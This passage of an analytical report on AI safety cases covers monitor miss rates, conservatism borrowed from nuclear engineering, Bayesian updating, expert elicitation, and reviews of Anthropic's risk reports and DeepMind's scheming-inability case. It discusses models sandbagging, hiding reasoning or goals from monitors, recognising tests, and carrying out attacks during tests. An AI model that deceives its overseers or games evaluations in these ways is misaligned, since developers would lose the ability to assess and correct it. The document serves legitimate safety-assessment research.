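where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected harm from a successful one, f(t) is the distribution of the time people spend on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. The risk that the assistant adds, which Clymer and colleagues call uplift, is the expected harm with the assistant minus the expected harm without it.

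The safeguards change p(t). If a person would need 60 days to make all the necessary requests to an unprotected assistant, and the safeguards add another 60 days, the person reaches the same chance of success after 120 days. Fewer people will persist that long, so the risk falls.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| Harm per successful attempt | Expert judgement |
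| Time people are willing to spend | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests |
| Requests a novice makes per day | Expert judgement, informed by capability tests |
| Time the safeguards cost | Red-team tests, adjusted and extrapolated |

Only the last input comes from a test of the safeguards. How much it matters compared with the judgements depends on the form of the equation, as a simplified version with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attempt succeeds if the person persists for the full 120 days and fails otherwise, and the time people persist follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days. Then e^(−120/30), or 1.8%, of attempts succeed, compared with 13.5% without safeguards.

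| Change to the example | Share of attempts that succeed | Expected harm with the assistant, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 1 |
| Twice as many attempts | 1.8% | 2 times |
| Safeguards cost 30 days instead of 60 | 5.0% | 2.7 times |
| People persist for 60 days on average instead of 30 | 13.5% | 7.4 times |

A twofold error in people's persistence, which experts have to guess, matters far more here than a twofold error in the delay, which the red team measured. With other numbers, the error in the delay could matter more, but a developer can't make up for a poor guess about persistence by testing the safeguards more thoroughly.

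Clymer and colleagues handle these unknowns pessimistically at almost every step. They list six assumptions behind the equations, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". Two of these are that attempts are independent and that novices would make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues also make the test easier for the attacker than real use would be. The red team is more skilled than the novices it stands in for, may tackle the requests in any order, and can submit wrong answers without penalty, whereas a novice who acted on a wrong answer would lose time.

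Clymer and colleagues also run a simulation that gives the safeguards no credit from a certain day onwards. With example inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because people who start or continue an attempt still need time to finish it. The developer plans to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it would act in time. This is a clever use of the no-credit assumption because it bounds the damage from a total failure without estimating its probability. But the three months have to cover noticing the failure as well as fixing it. The simulation also holds the rate of attempts constant, although news that the safeguards had failed might attract more people. The argument also doesn't cover harms that take only days to carry out, which they leave as an open problem.

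The safety case's evidence that the six assumptions and the experts' estimates are pessimistic is itself "expert assessment". Much can depend on this assessment. When the red team finds a weakness, the developer patches it after three successful requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first, while in real use it patches only every 24 hours. The tested safeguards therefore adapt faster than the real ones, which would normally make the test too lenient. Clymer and colleagues call the change conservative because experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three successful requests a day. If a novice could benefit from ten, the test would overstate the protection.

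Clymer and colleagues call their equations a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. They still think an uncertain model is usually better than no model.

### When a pessimistic value misleads

Calling a value pessimistic may mean only that it is higher than someone's best guess. Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by British nuclear operators, defines conservatism as an approach expected to give a result on the safe side of the best estimate. By that definition, 2% is a conservative miss rate for a company whose best guess is 1%, even if the true rate is 30%. The guide describes an author who knew of two fires at a facility in ten years, argued that new precautions would prevent more, and used a frequency of one fire in 10,000 years. Multiplying that frequency by 100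 to be cautious would have given one fire in 100 years, which is still 20 times lower than the recorded rate.

High percentiles can also be insufficiently pessimistic. Safety Case Forum describes a set of 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste in which the 99th percentile of radioactivity was about 11 times the mean, but the most radioactive consignment so far was almost 100 times the mean. The nuclear operator could see this from its measurements. A company has no such measurements of a monitor's miss rate for serious attempts, so it can only give reasons why the true value should not be higher than the pessimistic one it chose.

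A value can also be pessimistic for one claim and optimistic for another. In the misuse model, an expert who overstates how often people succeed without the assistant may think the estimate is cautious, because it makes the world look more dangerous. But the developer subtracts that harm to find what the assistant adds, so the overstatement makes the assistant look safer. The coding-agent example has a similar problem. If the true yearly chance of a serious attempt is 0.5%, assuming 5% is pessimistic for the company's own risk. But the same assumption is optimistic if the company also argues that a thousand firms with pooled records would soon notice a faulty monitor, because they would have about five attempts a year to learn from, not the fifty that the assumption implies.

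The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) warns that one set of pessimistic inputs may not give pessimistic results for every safety limit, and that pessimistic assumptions can cancel each other out. It advises analysts to choose the inputs separately for each limit and to check how varying them changes the results. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers an assessor who knows that a self-driving system has failed but not in which way, and who tries to allow for this pessimistically. Some of these attempts were conservative and others were not. An assessor who ignored the different types of failure could conclude that a modest amount of failure-free driving would restore confidence, when a pessimistic analysis that distinguished them showed that it would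 take vastly more, or that no amount would be enough.

A company can also use the same margin to excuse two separate weaknesses. In the coding-agent example, the limit on the overall miss rate is 20%. If the monitor reads only 85% of actions and misses 1% of the harmful ones among them, the overall rate is 16%, which is acceptable. If it reads every action but misses 10% of the harmful ones, the rate is 10%, which is also acceptable. But if it reads only 85% of actions and misses 10% of the harmful ones among them, the rate is 23.5%, which is above the limit. Safety Case Forum reports that people do cite one conservative assumption in answer to a series of separate problems, until no margin is left.

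Too much pessimism causes different problems. If three numbers that are multiplied together are each ten times too high, the result is 1,000 times too high. Safety Case Forum describes an operator that overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and installed an interlock to keep people out while fuel was there. In a check with real fuel, the door still opened, because the radiation was too weak to trigger the interlock or to be a concern. Besides costing money, exaggerating an accident risk can cause harm by prompting extra maintenance, during which workers receive real doses of radiation, or by delaying the removal of a hazard. Clymer and colleagues fear that overly pessimistic tests would amount to "crying wolf" and burden AI companies needlessly.

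Stacking pessimistic assumptions is especially unhelpful for choosing between options. Suppose a company can afford either a new monitor that halves the miss rate or better backups that halve the chance of grave harm after a miss. By the company's best estimates, the two options reduce the risk equally. But if its safety case assumes that every miss leads to grave harm, the backups appear to achieve nothing, and the company will buy the monitor even if the backups cost a tenth as much. If the safety case instead assumes that the monitor catches nothing, the company has no reason to improve it.

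### Best estimate plus uncertainty

Nuclear engineers once commonly made up for limited knowledge by setting everything to a pessimistic value, but this is now rare, according to the IAEA. The IAEA advises against such fully conservative analysis except where scientific knowledge and experimental support are limited. In one alternative, called best estimate plus uncertainty, the analyst gives each important input a range of values with probabilities, runs the calculation many times with values drawn from these ranges, and checks how often the result stays within the limit. Regulators typically want 95% confidence that at least 95% of results would comply. If the runs are independent, 59 are enough to show this, provided they all comply.

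For the coding agent, suppose the company can defend these ranges, which are again invented:

| Input | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt | 5% | 20% |
| Miss rate | 1% | 8% |
| Chance of grave harm after a miss | 10% | 40% |

Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives a risk of 1 in 156 a year, well above the target of 1 in 1,000. But if the inputs are independent, all three are unlikely to be that high at once. If each also follows a log-normal distribution, a common choice for quantities that can vary by large factors, the 95th percentile of the risk itself is about 1 in 1,150, which meets the target.

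The difference comes from assuming that the three inputs are independent, which is doubtful for an AI agent. A more capable agent might make more serious attempts, be harder to catch and do more damage after a miss. If the inputs rose and fell together perfectly, the 95th percentile of the risk would be 1 in 156 after all. The IAEA requires analysts to identify and quantify such dependencies, which they can do for temperatures and pressures in a reactor because they have measurements.

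The main difficulty with ranges is also a lack of data. The IAEA expects analysts to validate the computer model and to take the ranges from experiments and plant records. When they cannot, they should use a pessimistic value for that input. A company that made up a range for its monitor's miss rate would still be guessing, and the guess would be harder to spot in a distribution than in a single number.

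For calculations of radiation dose, Safety Case Forum suggests a compromise: use roughly the 95th percentile for two inputs and the mean for all the others. For calculations that multiply probabilities, it normally recommends best estimates throughout. The coding-agent calculation multiplies probabilities, but nuclear operators often have failure records to support their best estimates, and the company has no such records for serious attempts.

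Pessimistic values therefore work best when the company has to show whether it meets a fixed limit, has only one or two inputs without data, and can still meet the limit with those inputs set pessimistically. If the limit were 1 in 100, setting the miss rate at 100% would be a more convincing way to show that the company meets it than using any distribution. Best estimates with stated uncertainty are better for comparing safeguards, for finding which input contributes most to the risk, and for cases with so many uncertain inputs that setting them all pessimistically would rule out everything.

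The company can also combine ranges with pessimistic values, as nuclear analysts often do. It could use ranges for quantities it has records of, such as the share of actions the monitor reads and how often backups work, and a pessimistic value for the miss rate in a serious attempt. To choose between the monitor and the backups, it would run the calculation again with its best estimate of the miss rate and report both results.

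## Arguing that a failure is implausible

A company that sets its monitor's miss rate pessimistically still has to explain why the true rate should not be higher. It will usually do so with a plausibility argument, which gives reasons other than measurements for thinking that a failure is unlikely. In the coding-agent example, the 5% chance of a serious attempt needs such an argument even more than the miss rate does, because planted cases don't measure how often the agent would attempt something serious on its own.

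### Ability, tendency and missing signs

A developer can argue that its system cannot cause the failure. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined whether Anthropic's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, one of the pilot report's central claims was that Claude Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.

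The claim's unstated premise is that the tests brought out everything the model can do. METR thought Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very expensive setup, such as taking a vote among 1,000 attempts. It did not think this made the model dangerous, because the setup would be impractical and reliable hour-long work is still far below what sabotage would require. A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic argued that this would help with few goals, since people give an unreliable model less to do. METR disagreed, because a model might gain by hiding its abilities until it had a better opportunity.

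An argument from inability also assumes that the failure requires the missing ability. An agent might delete a database by mistake, so showing that it cannot carry out an elaborate plot does not rule out the deletion.

Developers also argue that a system would not tend to cause a failure, even if it could. In the argument sketches that Anthropic published in 2024, a hypothetical developer tests whether training rewards deception. The developer gives the model a private scratchpad that does not affect the reward, and adjusts the model until 10% to 90% of its samples contain deceptive reasoning. If honest samples earn more reward on average than deceptive ones, no type of deception earns more than honesty, and deception becomes rarer as training goes on, the developer concludes that this training does not make the model deceptive.

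This argument depends on the unstated assumption that the model's behaviour in training and tests carries over to the situations that matter. According to Anthropic, this requires that the model is not already deceptive before this stage of training, that its written reasoning is at least as powerful as any reasoning it does not write down, and that any change that makes it more deceptive in use also shows up in training. Anthropic called these assumptions "plausible but not watertight".

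It also acknowledged that the model might still deceive occasionally, and that a full safety case "would probably need to justify" accepting this. It suggested arguing that a model that deceives 1% of the time while grading a test can change the result by at most 1%. That argument works for an average over many cases, but it would not work for a monitor if the 1% included the only serious attempt of the year.

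Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 argues that Claude Opus 4.6 lacks dangerous tendencies. It says the model's training tasks were too narrow to reward seeking power. Anthropic had no precise definition of "narrow", so it asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, to score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage such behaviour. None scored above 18, apart from a few environments where the scoring failed. These scores are judgements about the design of the tasks, not probabilities that training on them goes wrong. The report also says that when Anthropic's researchers deliberately tried to create misaligned models, small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce a model with a consistent hidden goal. Most of those experiments used less capable models than Opus 4.6.

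Developers can also argue that a failure would have left signs, and that nobody has seen any. Anthropic noted that Opus 4.6's predecessors had been widely used, sometimes for relatively high-stakes work. It reasoned that it would probably have seen warning signs if any of them had consistently pursued dangerous goals, and it had seen none. Opus 4.6 resembled its immediate predecessor in training and ability, so Anthropic considered dangerous goals very unlikely in the new model too.

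This argument assumes that the signs would have appeared, that someone was in a position to see them, and that this person would have recognised them. Anthropic acknowledged that the argument depends on experience with a similar model that is not dramatically less capable, and on good visibility into how people use that model, so the argument can't show in advance that all future models will be safe. Anthropic also considered a model so cautious that it does nothing noticeable for many months. It thought such a model very unlikely to arise without earlier, less careful failures that would have revealed the danger. But that is also an argument from missing signs, so it does little to reassure anyone who doubts that people would have noticed the earlier failures.

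The arguments also depend on one another. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of dangerous goals, but this is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden such goals from the testers. Anthropic therefore also claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to do so, and it considered none of its claims sufficient alone. As models become more capable, this second claim becomes harder to defend, which makes the test results weaker evidence.

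### From reasons to a number

Bayes' rule shows how much such evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

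Suppose the company with the coding agent claims that its agent has no tendency to make serious harmful attempts. Before deployment, it considers this 90% likely, which gives odds of 9 to 1. The agent then runs for a year and nobody notices a warning sign. Such a year is certain if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the company thinks its staff had an 80% chance of noticing something, so a quiet year had a 20% chance. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, which raises the odds to 45 to 1. The probability that the agent has the tendency falls from 10% to 1 in 46, or 2.2%.

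A more sceptical reviewer might start at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The same evidence then moves the odds to 5 to 1 against the agent having the tendency, a probability of 17%. The reviewer and the company agree on how strong the evidence from the quiet year is, but their final probabilities differ by a factor of almost eight.

| Probability of the tendency beforehand | After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 20 |
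|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.55% |
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 4.8% |

Suppose that an agent with the tendency has a 50% chance of making a serious attempt in a year, and an agent without it never makes one. A 10% probability of the tendency then gives the 5% chance of an attempt in the original example. After the quiet year, the chance of an attempt falls to 1.1%, and the yearly risk of grave harm falls from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 92,000. The risk after the quiet year is 1 in 12,000 for someone who initially gave the tendency a 50% probability, and about 1 in a million for someone who gave it 1%.

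Strong evidence would eventually bring these people to agree, but a quiet year is strong evidence only if the company is very good at noticing trouble. To reduce the probability of the tendency from 10% to 0.1%, the company needs a likelihood ratio of 111, so its staff would have to notice the tendency more than 99% of the time if it existed. Nobody has measured that detection rate either. If the monitor does most of the watching, underestimating its miss rate also makes the chance of an attempt look too low.

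Passing a test works the same way. Suppose a model with a dangerous tendency would pass a set of tests 20% of the time if it did not recognise them as tests, and every time if it did. If it never recognises them, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 5. The ratio falls to 1.7 if it recognises half of such test sets, and to 1.09 if it recognises nine in ten. In that last case, a pass would reduce a 10% probability of the dangerous tendency only to 9.3%. In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that this could weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

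Multiplying the ratios from several pieces of evidence can overstate their combined strength. If the model passes two sets of tests, each with a ratio of 5, the company might multiply the ratios to get 25 and reduce the probability of failure from 10% to 0.44%. But if any model that passes the first set would also pass the second, the second adds no evidence, and the probability stays at the 2.2% reached after the first set.

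### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published the fullest public examples of plausibility arguments for AI, and it states their conclusions in words rather than numbers. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) covers the whole company and rates four threats. It rates the risk of sabotage by AI models as "very low but not negligible", and gives the same rating to the risk that individuals or small groups would use the models to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rates the risk from automated research as very low, and the risk from novel chemical or biological weapons as low with substantial uncertainty. In April, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Claude Mythos Preview slightly higher than before, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) raised that rating by a full step.

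| Date | Main models | Rating of misalignment or sabotage risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor, Model 2 | Low |

The August report has a more explicit structure than the earlier ones. Its claims about misalignment amount to a multiplication:

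risk = probability of misalignment × expected harm if it exists × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop.

Anthropic applies this separately to different kinds of misalignment. For known kinds, and for unknown kinds that appear only in particular situations, it combines the first two factors and rates the expected harm as low. It considers safeguards likely to prevent catastrophic harm from these. Anthropic uses "pervasive" for misalignment that is severe, unknown and present across most situations. It considers this kind very unlikely, but considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent it from causing a catastrophe.

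If "somewhat likely" means 60%, the safeguards leave 40% of the risk from pervasive misalignment, reducing it by a factor of only 2.5. Nearly all the reassurance about this kind of misalignment therefore has to come from the claim that it is very unlikely to exist.

Anthropic supports that claim with four weaker ones. It considers pervasive misalignment unlikely given its experience with earlier models, somewhat unlikely given its attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, somewhat unlikely given how it trained the current models, and unlikely given its tests of them. Suppose "unlikely" means 15%, "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and each rating is what someone starting at 50% would conclude from that evidence alone. If the four bodies of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to about 175, which leaves a 0.6% probability of pervasive misalignment. If they all contain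 the same information, the probability stays at 15%. "Very unlikely" could describe a figure near 0.6% but hardly one near 15%, so whether the rating is justified depends on how much the evidence overlaps. At least some overlap seems likely, since a model that could hide its goals from the testers might also have hidden them from users.

Rating a risk in words avoids the false precision of a figure such as 0.6%. In its 2024 sketches, Anthropic left out explicit probabilities because it could not yet tell how much confidence future research would justify. But multiplying "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely" requires choosing a number for each, and two readers who choose different numbers may think they agree. A verbal rating is also hard to prove wrong, because if a disaster followed a rating of "low", the developer could say that low risks sometimes come true.

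Press accounts give two reasons for the change from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes it to recent cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models, including attacks that three of the models carried out during tests. A Russian-language news report, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), links it to a fault that switched off safeguards on some of the company's platforms and went unnoticed for eleven months. The report quotes Anthropic as writing that this discovery made it more likely that there are other problems it does not know about.

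The second reason makes sense under Bayes' rule even though the fault was not a sign of misalignment, because an argument from missing signs depends on how reliably people would notice them. Suppose that, after the fault, the company with the coding agent believes its staff would notice a dangerous tendency only 50% of the time, not 80%. The likelihood ratio of a quiet year falls from 5 to 2. With a prior of 10%, the probability of a dangerous tendency after a quiet year is then 5.3% instead of 2.2%, although the agent has done nothing new.

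The blogger thezvi, however, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring overall, provided that Anthropic had not left out the worst, because it disclosed no more mistakes than thezvi had expected. Bad news can reasonably lower a reader's estimate of risk if the reader had feared worse, so the same disclosure can move two readers' estimates in opposite directions.

### METR's reviews

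In its review of the pilot, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. It graded each major claim on the quality of the reasoning and information behind it, and found no issue serious enough to overturn a key conclusion. METR had more information than the public, including an unredacted copy, an internal review, interviews with staff and answers to a checklist of assumptions. Anthropic addressed many of METR's objections before publication. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant and nine minor.

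METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about reasoning that a model does not write down. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might need only simple reasoning to pursue a misaligned goal or realise that it is being tested, and could do that reasoning without writing it down. Opus 4 could therefore be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without this becoming obvious in the tests, and METR thought Anthropic might be overconfident about both the model's tendencies and the reliability of monitoring. METR still considered such reasoning unlikely, because of experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. These are the same kinds of plausibility argument that Anthropic used, so METR's agreement is not a measurement of the risk.

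METR also asked Anthropic to make clearer which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. Some of the evidence gave the conclusion very little support. For example, Anthropic had cited Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign that the model could not execute complex plans, but METR saw almost no connection between the two. A capable model is about as likely to be vulnerable to jailbreaks as an incapable one, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1, and the vulnerability should barely change anyone's estimate of the model's capability.

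METR's later *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic generally presented the evidence clearly but could have added analysis in places. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* of February 2026 was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate research and development, and that the catastrophic risk from such automation was therefore very low. That conclusion may still be true, but METR did not think the report supported it adequately, as a safety case is supposed to.

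In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had explained in its 2024 sketches that an early warning test that does not trigger is essentially an argument that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A developer can rely less on that argument if its model may have crossed the threshold, even if the risk is still low for other reasons.

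A reviewer's agreement is good evidence of low risk only if the reviewer would have disagreed had the risk been high. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers in this position can find gaps in the reasoning, but they will probably not notice if the report leaves out an important fact. For the November review, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data, so METR had a better chance of finding such omissions.

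Anthropic also asked one of the models under assessment, Mythos 5, to review the August report. According to the Russian-language report, the model's review described the August report as mostly candid but one section as more reassuring than the full record allowed. People can check this criticism against the record. Praise from the model would have been weak evidence, because a misaligned model would also have a strong reason to praise the report.

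### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for the claim that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind argues that, to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and what setting it is in. DeepMind then cites tests on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real abilities, as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safety case externally in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

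Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months. They first read it separately and noted their concerns, so that they would not adopt one another's views. They then worked out how an AI system inside the company might cause severe harm, checked every step of the argument, looked for counter-examples, and wrote three arguments against relying on the case. They set out to show that the system was not safe, to offset the bias of authors who want their case to succeed. DeepMind clarified the main claim early on and had a chance to comment on a draft, but was not otherwise involved.

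Several of the reviewers' concerns were about what the case covers. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. The case applies to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. DeepMind also did not state what would make the case invalid. This matters because some of the abilities behind stealth and situational awareness also make a model more useful, so the developer is working to improve them.

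The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe damage, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. It labelled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph based on past experience with employees. They offered two counter-examples, neither of which involved stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

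The CrowdStrike outage is the better example because it cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, while Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. The two incidents refute a claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but both were accidents, so they do not show how often someone would get away with deliberate sabotage. DeepMind could still argue that such harm is rare, but it would then need an estimate of how rare, and tests of the model's stealth do not provide one.

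The reviewers then found that DeepMind's test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the level of stealth that would matter in real use. For situational awareness, they likewise found moderate support for what the tests measured directly and weak support for the stronger claim. The awareness tests were narrow, the stealth tests overlapped more than one would expect from their number, and DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.

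The difference could be large. Suppose "moderate" evidence meant a likelihood ratio of 5 and "weak" evidence a ratio of 2. Someone who began with a 50% probability that the model had dangerous stealth would lower it to 17% on moderate evidence and 33% on weak evidence. A safety case that quoted 17% for the stronger claim would understate the probability by about half.

Barrett and colleagues considered the safety case unusually clear and praised DeepMind for publishing both the case and the tests. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or had meant it only as research. Some of the gaps they found would be normal in a research paper.

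The main findings omit likelihood ratios because the numbers would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results carried over to real use. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the tests from different angles, but did not find its results directly useful.

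## Obtaining a number from expert judgement

A plausibility argument may convince a reader that a monitor will rarely miss a serious attempt, but the company with the coding agent still needs a figure for its calculation. If it has no data, it can ask experts. Engineers have done this formally since the 1970s. They call it structured expert judgement, or expert elicitation, and its procedures are meant to keep the answer from depending on how someone phrased the question or who spoke first.

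### The steps of an elicitation

The company begins by choosing experts. For a monitor's miss rate, it would want people who have built monitors, people who have tested them as attackers, and people who study how agents misbehave, few of them its own staff. Finding such people is hard. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine agreed to take part.

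The company then defines a quantity that someone could in principle observe. For example, it could ask experts, "If this version of the agent made 1,000 serious harmful attempts on our live systems, how many would the monitor fail to flag?" Nobody will run that experiment, but its result would give the answer. "How reliable is the monitor?" is too vague, because no outcome would prove an answer wrong. The company also has to specify whether attempts that the monitor never reads count as misses.

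Next, each expert answers alone and gives a range. Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Experts often give ranges that are too narrow, and letting them state their own confidence is meant to reduce this error. An expert might say, with 80% confidence, that the monitor would miss between 2 and 100 of the 1,000 attempts, with a best guess of 10.

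The experts see one another's answers and discuss their reasons, then each gives a second, private estimate. The discussion is useful when it reveals that someone misread the question or knows of a relevant incident. It isn't meant to produce agreement. If the experts shift their estimates towards the most senior person's, their answers will look more certain without being more accurate.

The best-known expert panels in nuclear safety worked on NUREG-1150, a study of severe accidents at five American power plants that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1990. Reviewers of a 1987 draft had criticised how the analysts chose the experts and how little of the experts' reasoning they recorded. For the final version, the analysts assembled new panels, trained them in stating probabilities, gave them time to prepare, questioned each expert separately and averaged the answers with equal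 weights. These changes addressed much of the criticism. But the analysts did not test the experts on questions with known answers, so they could not measure which experts deserved more trust.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed such a test in the late 1980s. In their method, now called the classical model, experts answer the target questions and a set of seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts do not know. The analyst gives more weight to experts who do well on the seed questions. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, used seed questions about past changes in food prices and target questions about price changes under different Brexit scenarios.

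For each question, an expert usually states a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score measures how well the expert's record fits these percentages. Take two invented experts who answer ten seed questions:

| | Truth below the 5th percentile | Between the 5th and 50th | Between the 50th and 95th | Above the 95th | Calibration score |
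|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

To calculate the score, the analyst compares the share of answers in each bin, s, with the expected share, p:

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

where N is the number of seed questions and the sum runs over the four bins. T is 0.89 for expert A and 15.0 for expert B. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least that large by bad luck, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Expert B's ranges were much too narrow, since the truth fell outside them six times in ten instead of once.

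An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so the model also scores informativeness. For each question, the analyst sets a scale that covers all the experts' answers and the truth, with a margin of 10% at each end. The information score is Σ p ln(p/r), averaged over the questions, where r is the share of the scale that a bin takes up. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 adds no information beyond the scale and scores 0, while one who answers 10, 20 and 40 scores 0.88.

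An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. If expert A has an information score of 0.5 and expert B has 2, A still gets 99% of the weight, because calibration scores differ by far larger factors than information scores. The analyst can also give no weight to experts below a minimum calibration score, chosen to give the combined forecast the best score on the seeds. The combined forecast is often just one expert's forecast. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) includes a table of 33 studies, and in several of them the weighted combination has exactly the same scores as the best expert.

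### Whether the weights help on new questions

By 2006, analysts had run 45 such studies, in which performance weights generally did better than equal weights. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the same seed questions that had set the weights, so it may not show how well the method works on other questions. Analysts can rarely check this on the target questions, because they consult experts about things they can't observe.

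Researchers therefore set the weights with some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. Early tests gave conflicting results. In one analysis of 14 studies, performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance, and two later analyses by another pair of researchers reached opposite conclusions. These analyses left out one seed question at a time. Colson and Cooke consider this biased against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just before the test on that question. Colson and Cooke instead set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies from 2006 to 2015.

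Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended this to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. They also tested whether experts differ in skill or only score differently by chance. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. The real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in 20 studies, whereas two or three would be expected if the differences were only noise.

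This is good evidence that performance weights usually improve the combined score, though much of it comes from the method's inventor. It is weaker evidence that a company should use them for a safety case. On new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts had a lower average calibration score than the equally weighted ones (0.43 against 0.54), but a higher combined score because they were more informative. A company that wants a safe upper limit on a miss rate needs a range that contains the true value more than it needs a narrow one, so equal weights may be the better choice.

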